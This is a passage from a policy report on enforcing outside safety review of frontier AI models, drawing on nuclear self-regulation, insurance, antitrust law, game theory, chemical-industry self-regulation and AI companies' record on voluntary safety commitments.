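The strongest precedent for an industry disciplining its own members is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. The utilities founded INPO by the end of that year. Chief executives dominate its board, and their companies fund INPO according to how many reactors they own.

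The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection.

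The team spent two weeks analysing data from the plant, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing the report and reviewing it with INPO's president. It looked at maintenance, engineering and training, and watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to aim only to comply. It shared useful lessons with the whole industry but removed the plant's name.

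Each site got a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

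Besides avoiding embarrassment, utilities had a financial reason to comply. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, could see INPO's grades and charged well-rated plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried this, and if one had, the insurer's board would probably have discussed cancelling its cover.

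INPO also had a regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and that they had not created it to replace the NRC. But INPO met with the NRC four times a year and told it about serious problems at particular plants.

INPO had little influence at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, according to slides from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. Its reputation came largely from one case. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The NRC then ordered the plant to shut down.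 When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

Peach Bottom shows that peers can bring down a company's management, but it took more than three years and a government order.

### Whether INPO made plants safer

American nuclear plants improved a great deal after 1979. According to the National Commission, automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and collective radiation accident rates fell to about a sixth of their level in the 1980s. The commission concluded that INPO appeared to have helped.

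How much INPO helped is hard to establish. Every utility joined, so there is no comparison group of plants without it. The NRC tightened its rules in the same period, operators gained experience, and competition in electricity markets later gave many plants another reason to avoid shutdowns. In the American Nuclear Society's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative gave the utilities' staff most of the credit. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* lists self-regulation as one of four causes of the improvement, along with industry leadership, a better safety culture and first-line supervisors.

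The Union of Concerned Scientists has complained that some of INPO's inspections were not rigorous enough, and has questioned whether a body that the industry pays can be impartial. Nukewatch, a campaign group, objects that INPO's confidential reports leave the public less informed. Secrecy probably makes plant managers more candid, since they can admit mistakes without those becoming public, but it also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's grades.

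AI developers would find it hard to copy INPO. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Georgia. AI companies compete for the same customers and would worry about revealing trade secrets to inspectors. The National Commission expected the same problem among oil companies. It also recommended keeping any safety institute separate from the industry's lobbying group.

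Another difference is that INPO inspects a few reactor designs at fixed sites, while an AI developer may release several new models a year. One INPO inspection took 100 person-weeks if all 20 inspectors worked the full five weeks, more than three times the labor that went into METR's study of Anthropic's research. An AI institute could more easily inspect each company every year or two than inspect each model. It could grade security, monitoring and how management responds to warnings, and leave model testing to others.

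The nuclear industry's shared fear would be the hardest part of its self-regulation for AI companies to reproduce. The NRC has noted that utilities recognised an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. An AI disaster might do the same to AI companies, but a smaller failure at one company could send its customers to another.

### Insurance terms

An insurer could charge more or refuse cover if a developer released a model without outside review. The insurer would have its own money at stake, and it would act when it sold or renewed a policy, well before any harm. Nuclear insurance has this effect partly because federal rules require plant owners to carry it. American law doesn't generally require AI developers to insure against catastrophes, and the largest could pay for ordinary claims themselves. Insurers also have few past losses on which to base premiums, and one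 flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

The nuclear industry has another incentive that AI companies lack. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were insuring one another.

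Congress could create the same arrangement for AI. If eight developers had to split $8 billion in uninsured damage equally, each would owe $1 billion for one company's mistake, so each would have a strong reason to inspect its rivals. But the company at fault would owe only $1 billion too, so the law would need to let the others recover their money from it.

### A government order as backstop

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Musk would involve the government only if a company wasn't working on a flagged problem. This is a weak trigger, because a developer could assign two engineers to the problem, say truthfully that it was working on it, and release the model. A better trigger would be the developer's failure to fix the problem, as judged by someone else.

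CAISI could often do the checking, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all take part in its voluntary testing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*. But CAISI can't block a release, so the administration would have to rely on export controls or private pressure, as it did in June. Export controls give it less leverage over a developer whose customers are mostly American. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, but the developer could still release it in the United States.

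The National Commission on the BP spill thought that self-policing should supplement government oversight, never replace it. It cited a voluntary programme that the SEC started in 2004, which let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman called it "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the housing market.

### Which sanctions suit which scheme

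A testing window produces warnings quickly, so it works best with public objections and liability. A standing body can sign contracts, hold deposits and inspect companies regularly, which makes fines and insurance more practical. A rating scheme mostly informs buyers, so it depends on shops that refuse unrated products and officials who punish false labels.

| Sanction | Testing window | Standing body | Rating scheme |
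|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's public objection | Good fit, if the testing agreement allows it | Useful, but the body's own finding would be more credible | Weak, because buyers may dismiss it as advertising |
| Liability after a warning | Good fit, if reviewers write dated reports | Good fit, since its standards help to define reasonable care | Useful when a product harms the people its label should protect |
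| Fines and expulsion | Possible, if all participants sign a contract | Good fit, if members need what the body offers | Good fit, because the body can withdraw its label |
| Refusal by clouds or app stores | Possible, if the platform can confirm that the review took place | Good fit, with a certificate for each model | Good fit for apps, but not for websites |
| Insurance terms | Weak, because two weeks of tests reveal little about the company | Good fit, if insurers can see regular grades | Weak for catastrophes, but possible for ordinary consumer claims |
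| Penalties for false claims | Works only if the developer advertises the review | Useful for false statements about membership or audits | Good fit, because every label is a public claim |
| Government order | Necessary if a developer ignores a serious warning | Good fit, if an agency supervises the body | Rarely necessary, except for products that endanger children |

A developer that refuses to join any self-regulatory body avoids fines and expulsion, but lawsuits, platforms, insurers and the government can still put pressure on it. Platforms could probably act soonest. A cloud provider could require a review in its next contract with a developer, without waiting for Congress to pass a law or for someone to be harmed and sue.

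## Competition law and the risk that rivals abuse the process

Most of the schemes described so far involve competitors agreeing on when they may sell their products. Under American competition law, usually called antitrust law, such agreements are suspect even when the companies mean well. The law also gives some protection to a developer whose rivals use a safety review to keep its product off the market.

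### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, as illegal in themselves, or "per se", and don't let the companies justify them. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, often by proving that the companies have power over the market. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. Per se cases are much easier for plaintiffs to win, so the judge's classification of the agreement matters a lot.

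Section 1 does not apply to a developer that decides on its own to hold back a model, because it has made no agreement. A customer or an excluded company can sue for three times its loss plus legal fees if the developer agrees on the delay with competitors. The Justice Department can also prosecute clear-cut cartels as crimes.

### Agreements to delay a release

Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that a coordinated pause may be the most useful safety measure available to the labs, but that a court could easily see it as an agreement to restrict output, a textbook restraint of trade. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) raises the same concern about developers jointly limiting a model's first release to trusted partners. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious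 project that gets close to human-level AI first. Felstead thinks keeping this commitment might require an illegal agreement with the other project.

Good intentions are a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can make an exception. AI developers would be making much the same argument if they said that they had to delay releases because competition was making them careless.

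They would do better to argue that testing improves the product and requires the delay. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to a restraint that a legitimate joint project needs. Musk's one- or two-week window fits this description fairly well, since rivals can't test a model before release unless its developer waits. The developer may also release the model when the window closes, whatever the reviewers think, which makes the plan weak as a safety measure but easier to defend in court. Coordinated pausing is harder to defend because Company B would have to stop work on a model that nobody had tested.

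A well-meant industry code can break competition law, as a case about television advertising shows. The National Association of Broadcasters had a voluntary code that limited advertising minutes per hour and barred advertisers from promoting two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than 60 seconds. The Justice Department sued, and in 1982 a federal judge in Washington held that the two-product rule was illegal per se because it made advertisers buy more airtime than they wanted. He left the limits on advertising minutes to be decided at trial. The broadcasters settled and soon abandoned the whole code, including the parts on programme content that the government had not challenged.

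AI developers could make a similar mistake when deciding which releases must go through the window. If each developer had to carry out 42 reviews a year, they might be tempted to agree to release at most two new models each a year. This would restrict supply to save the companies work. Agreeing to review only major releases would be much safer, because each company could still release as many models as it liked.

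### Sharing unreleased models

Courts generally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, unless the exchange is part of a price-fixing scheme. Testing a rival's model for biological or cyber risks would probably be legal on its own. The legal risk comes from the commercial information reviewers would learn during testing, which their employer could use to decide against cutting its own prices.

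Uncertainty about antitrust law seems to deter companies more than actual rulings do. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only public models in 2025 because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation by foreign labs. According to Just Security, they had not discussed how to counter it. Companies that don't want to cooperate may also be using antitrust as an excuse, and Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries play a part.

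Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the antitrust debate suggests. That is probably true of testing and incident reporting, but agreeing to delay a release is legally riskier.

### Agreements to shut out a product

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is the closest precedent for cloud providers that refuse an untested model. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, which made a ceramic heater, failed the tests twice. It alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that the association had approved heaters that were less safe. Gas companies belonging to the association then refused to supply gas to anyone who wanted to use the heater. The lower courts dismissed the lawsuit, but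 the Supreme Court held that these facts, if true, would break section 1. It objected to the joint refusal to supply gas, without which the heater was useless.

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google agreed not to host any model that lacked the planned Standards Authority's approval, they would be in a similar position to the gas companies. Google's position would be worse because it also makes competing models and helped to found the authority. The Court later softened the rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supplies shop without a hearing. It said that such an exclusion is normally illegal per se only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. The shop could buy its paper elsewhere, but a small AI developer might struggle to find another cloud provider with enough computing power.

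Rating bodies have had less legal trouble when they only give information. In 1970 the producer of *Tropic of Cancer* asked a federal court in New York to block the film's X rating, arguing that the rating system was an illegal boycott. The judge refused because the producer had not shown that it was likely to win. Miramax's 1990 lawsuit over *Atame!* relied on state law instead.

The MPA did worse in court when its members jointly withheld copies of their films. In 2003 the major studios agreed to stop sending advance copies to awards voters, because some had ended up with pirates. Independent producers, who relied on awards for publicity, sued under section 1, and a judge suspended the ban just over two months after the MPA announced it. The studios' concern about piracy was genuine, but each could have decided on its own to stop sending copies.

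An AI rating body could therefore label a companion chatbot unsuitable for children without much legal risk. Apple and Google could independently decide to keep unrated chatbots out of their app stores, but if they agreed to do so together, a developer could cite *Radiant Burners* in a suit against them.

### False alarms from competitors

In 1971 McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a smaller company, had just won an important customer from it with a device that included a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the safety code for boilers, and a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was vice-chairman of the subcommittee responsible. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped plan a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the code. The chairman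 then drafted ASME's reply, which implied that such a device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used the reply to put customers off Hydrolevel.

A jury awarded Hydrolevel $3.3 million in damages, before tripling. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that ASME itself was liable, although it had not approved the plan and gained nothing from it. Customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME, and the Court thought making ASME pay would encourage it to prevent such abuse.

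The equivalent step in the AI schemes is the warning that a model is unsafe. Suppose an engineer on loan from Google to the Standards Authority writes, on the authority's letterhead, that a startup's model fails its biological tests. If the engineer did this to help Google and the startup lost $100 million in sales, the authority could owe $300 million. An authority with three main funders would probably have to ask them for the money.

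Under Musk's plan, each rival would issue warnings in its own name. A developer suing under section 1 would have to prove that two or more companies had acted together. If one reviewer lied on its own, the developer could sue for false advertising or for damaging false statements about its product, but it would have to prove that the warning was false, which is difficult when the warning concerns a risk that may never materialise. Honest mistakes can also look like sabotage. The automated grader that marked down Claude's harmless answers in 2025 would have looked suspicious if OpenAI had published the scores just before a Claude launch.

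Putting decisions to a vote does not stop rivals from abusing the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires wanted to keep plastic tubing out of a widely used fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, but the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law. It accepted that safety standards can help consumers if the procedure stops members with a financial interest from biasing the result. A vote among seven rivals on whether to extend a developer's testing window would have no such protection, since all seven would have a financial interest.

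### The European rule

Developers that sell in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It bans agreements between companies that have the aim or effect of restricting competition, and specifically mentions limits on production and technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An agreement is still legal if it meets four conditions:

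1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in it is indispensable.
4. It does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The companies have to prove all four conditions. A short window with published tests might qualify. An open-ended pause by every leading lab would probably fail the fourth.

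Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, agreements on standards normally raise no concerns if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A compulsory safety standard written by three companies would not get this protection automatically, though it could still be lawful.

Joint standards can also hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers should therefore agree only on minimum standards and leave each company free to test for longer or add stronger safeguards.

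### What the companies could do themselves

One common precaution is a clean team, a small group of employees who may see a competitor's confidential information but have no role in pricing, sales or product planning. Companies planning a merger often use clean teams. A clean team could test a rival's model and tell its own management only whether the model had passed, ideally without giving a launch date. Its members would also need to stay away from product work for some time afterwards, and a small lab may not be able to spare them.

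Independent testers would keep the information away from competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could notify the other developers when a model fails, which would avoid some of the antitrust concerns. But if every developer signs a contract to pause whenever the auditor reports a failure, a court may still find an agreement among the developers. Similarly, in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among book publishers through its separate contracts with them.

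Fixed criteria would make bad-faith objections harder. Participants could publish the pass marks before testing starts, apply them to every developer, and require any reviewer who objects to hand over the exact prompts and answers. A neutral tester would then repeat the test before anyone issued a public warning.

The repeat test would have to be larger than the original. Suppose a reviewer reports that a model gave useful help with 3 of 200 dangerous requests, and the true rate is 1.5%. If the neutral tester also sends 200 requests, there is about a 5% chance that it gets no useful answers, and an honest reviewer would appear to have made a false report. With 1,000 requests, the chance is less than one in a million. The organisers could also record each reviewer's objections and whether repeat tests confirmed them. One failed repetition would be weak evidence of abuse, but a reviewer would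 struggle to explain why its objections regularly failed, and only when they were against its closest competitor.

### Guidance from the authorities

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion, before they start working together. The answer often takes months, which is too slow for responding to a newly discovered vulnerability but should be fast enough for setting up a permanent testing scheme. A favourable answer makes action by that agency unlikely, but it does not stop a private company or a state from suing.

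The two agencies have had no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors since they withdrew the old ones in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman of the FTC, voted against the withdrawal and said that it had "left millions of businesses in the dark", according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked the public for advice on new guidelines. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted the agencies to presume that joint AI research is good for competition if it keeps to activities such as research, testing and validation. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said only that the United States should be an AI giant without companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*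 (2026). As of August the agencies had issued nothing on AI security, according to Just Security.

The European Commission also gives informal guidance. In July 2025 it approved a plan by port operators to cooperate on buying electric equipment, which suggests it might consider a request from AI developers.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers another partial protection. Courts judge joint research ventures registered under the act by the rule of reason, and the companies involved pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust case. A 2004 amendment extended this protection to standards organisations with open and balanced procedures, but not to the companies that take part in them. The act also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not cover a coordinated pause. Felstead suggests that Congress amend it to allow temporary pauses in response to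 specific dangers.

### A statutory exemption

In June 2026 U.S. Representative Bob Latta proposed an exemption from competition law for AI companies in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. On 23 July Latta, another representative and two senators introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI risks, including help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first told the Justice Department in writing about the specific risk and the planned restriction.

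A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. Companies receiving information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a delay likely to increase overall risk, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead.

The bill would probably protect a reviewer who tests whether a rival's unreleased model would help with weapons. It fits Musk's routine window less well, because the companies would have to name a specific risk before the delay, and the delay is meant to find out whether one exists. The bill would not cover ratings for children's chatbots, because its list of risks does not include unsuitable content.

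The bill would not require the Justice Department to approve a delay or the companies to wait for its answer, and it sets no maximum length for a delay. The public could not see the notice, so a startup might not learn why its competitors had all stopped offering a service. The bill states that its protection for sharing information does not permit boycotts or price-fixing, but it does not repeat this for agreements to delay. The companies would still have to prove their purpose in court, but Congress could easily add the same exclusion for agreements to delay, along with a time limit.

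Two contributors to Just Security consider abuse highly unlikely with these safeguards. They belong to an institute that advised the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral. Their best argument is the precedent of cyber threat sharing. In 2014 the antitrust agencies announced that companies could share information about cyber threats, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed an exemption the next year. A stopgap keeps that exemption in force only until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend it to 2035 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

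The politics became harder after Amodei asked in September for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could slow down together. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson, speaking for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that in August he had pointed to near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition. A coordinated slowdown would make those releases less frequent.

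Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In October the administration dismissed the companies' request for a much broader exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As of early December, Congress had not enacted either exemption.

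Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One noted the "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications" (US Chamber of Commerce, *AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Another thought that major developers had already shown they would not put safety first, and preferred direct regulation. Guidance looks like the better first step for testing and sharing information. It would do less for coordinated delays, which are the conduct most likely to be illegal, because it can't stop private lawsuits.

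### Whether small developers would be shut out

Ferguson also said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers, according to Godoy. The cost of outside testing could be one such barrier. If an outside review costs $2 million per model, a developer that releases six models a year would pay $12 million. That is 0.06% of revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion, but 20% for a startup with sales of $60 million. The startup would also have to find people to review other developers' models.

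Large companies can also write rules that suit their own products. Those that sell access to closed models lose nothing by agreeing that nobody should publish a frontier model's weights, and they get rid of a cheap competitor. The rule may also have a good safety reason, so outsiders can't infer the companies' motive from it. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

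Small developers have had little say so far, and no startup belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Small developers also can't prepare for tests they haven't seen. Stan reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish its framework for reviewing models, arguing that secrecy helped the biggest labs.

Supporters of testing reply that it need only cover the most capable models. Hassabis would exempt startups and universities whose models fall below his thresholds. Alaga and Schuett would apply their scheme only to frontier models. They think publishing the weights of other models, which are the vast majority, is often valuable. On this view, a 20-person company that adapts an existing model for dentists would be unaffected.

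This answers most of the objection, but the threshold is hard to set. If it is a fixed level of capability, small developers will reach it as the technology gets cheaper, and the scheme will gradually cover much of the industry. If it rises with the frontier, a model that would have required testing last year could be released untested this year, although it is just as dangerous. A fixed threshold for each danger is better for safety, provided somebody raises it when defences improve, for example after hospitals fix the flaws that a model could exploit.

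Some open-weight models are among the most capable, so an exemption for everything below the frontier would not help developers such as the maker of Kimi K3. Exempting all open-weight models would leave out releases that nobody can reverse. It would be fairer to give them the same tests and pass marks as closed models, while taking into account that users can remove the safeguards. Some would fail for that reason even if a closed model with the same abilities passed. The scheme would need testers who did not work for companies selling closed models, to show that the rule was not simply protecting those companies' products.

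## Why voluntary arrangements may fail

A developer that waits for outside tests bears all the losses from its delay but gets only part of the benefit, because a disaster at any AI company could damage the reputation of all of them. Each company is therefore tempted to let the others wait instead. A simple model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, shows when companies would give in to this temptation and how large a penalty would remove it.

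### The incentive to release early

Suppose developers A and B have finished similar models, and each can wait for the tests or release early. If both wait, each earns 3 (in hundreds of millions of dollars). If only one releases early, it takes customers from the other and earns 4, while the one that waited earns 1. If both release early, neither gains a lead, customers trust both less, and each earns 2. The table gives A's payoff first.

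| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Releasing early is better for A whatever B does. If B waits, A earns 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If B releases early, A earns 2 by doing the same and 1 by waiting. Game theorists say that early release "dominates" waiting. The same reasoning applies to B, so both release early and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait doesn't change the result if there is no penalty for breaking it.

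Developers release models again and again, though, so each can punish the other later. Suppose each waits for as long as the other does, but releases early forever once the other has broken the agreement. Let δ be how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Waiting in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). Breaking the agreement brings 4 now and 2 in every later round. Waiting is at least as good if

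3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. The agreement can hold only if both developers value the next round at least half as much as the present one.

That threshold seems easy to meet when a developer releases a model every two months, since a profit two months away is worth almost as much as a profit today. But the threshold rises if cheating is hard to detect. If B needs an extra round to notice that A has skipped the tests, A earns 4 twice before the punishment starts, and δ must be at least 0.71. A bigger reward for cheating also raises the threshold, so if releasing early alone earned 10 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 0.875.

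The threat of retaliation may also fail to stop a developer from breaking the agreement. If the developer expects its next model to speed up its research so much that nobody catches up, it has little reason to fear what rivals do later. Rivals would also retaliate by releasing more untested models, which the agreement was supposed to prevent.

A penalty works more directly. Suppose a developer that releases early always loses an amount F. If its rival waits, the developer earns 4 − F by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If its rival releases early, it earns 2 − F by releasing early and 1 by waiting. Once F is above 1, waiting is better in both cases, so neither developer has to trust the other. If only half of all early releases led to a penalty, F would have to be above 2. Penalties could range from fines to lost insurance, but companies can often avoid them by leaving a voluntary scheme.

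The payoffs are invented, and real companies care about more than the next launch. Still, Thomas thinks competition has already had this effect and cites OpenAI's decision to shorten its safety testing before release.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have tried self-regulation without penalties, and because American factories must report their toxic emissions, researchers could check whether it worked.

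In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its six codes contained over 100 management practices but no emissions targets. Each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

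In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each factory's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size, branch of the industry and year, because otherwise they would mostly have found that big factories pollute more.

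Firms that polluted more than expected for their size and branch were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was not statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so they could not firmly conclude that membership did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members, perhaps because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to them. Members may also have looked dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

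In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought King and Lenox's more cautious test was weak, because few firms joined or left during the period and the data on output were poor. They studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the effect of joining from the effect of being the kind of firm that joins, they looked at conditions at each firm's other plants. For example, if local rules force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but the rules don't directly make its Louisiana plant cleaner. Their method assumes that cleaner technology doesn't spread quickly between a firm's plants.

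They also found that members' plants did not cut pollution relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised toxicity-weighted air pollution, adjusted for plant size, by 7 to 9%. The average plant was reducing this pollution by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year's reduction.

The association later brought in outside inspections and a system for disciplining members. Andrew King, who co-wrote the first study, wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the programme then seemed to improve, with members more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. King has a stake in this judgement, because he believes his research prompted the reforms. But the change fits the game, in which promises start to work once there is a penalty for breaking them.

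AI developers' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care before the reforms, since each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them. The main difference is that no law requires AI companies to report every dangerous incident in a common format, the way factories must report their emissions. This makes the frameworks harder to check, and nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI companies.

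### What AI companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including to test their models with outside help and protect them from theft. Nine more had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company, using only what that company had published by the end of 2024.

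The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92%, but half of them had no models that generate images or audio and got full marks anyway. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the others 41%. This gap may be due more to differences between the companies than to the Forum, because some of the commitments made little sense for firms that mostly don't build models.

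These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero. Most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything. The scores also can't show whether a company did something because of its promise or would have done it anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, since the White House set up no way to monitor the companies. They suggest that signatories to any future commitments report on each one, for instance after six months.

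At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies each committed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). By that November there were 20 signatories, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had still not published a framework.

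A published framework could also contain little of substance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores were low partly because the standard was demanding, since AI companies have had only a few years to develop what aviation learned over decades. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had broken its commitments.

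Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. The institute noted that some companies now made pausing depend on what competitors did. Two Seoul signatories, Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no full safety framework two years after promising one.

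| Company | Score on the 2023 White House commitments | Safety Index grade, December 2025 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (for Google) | C | C |
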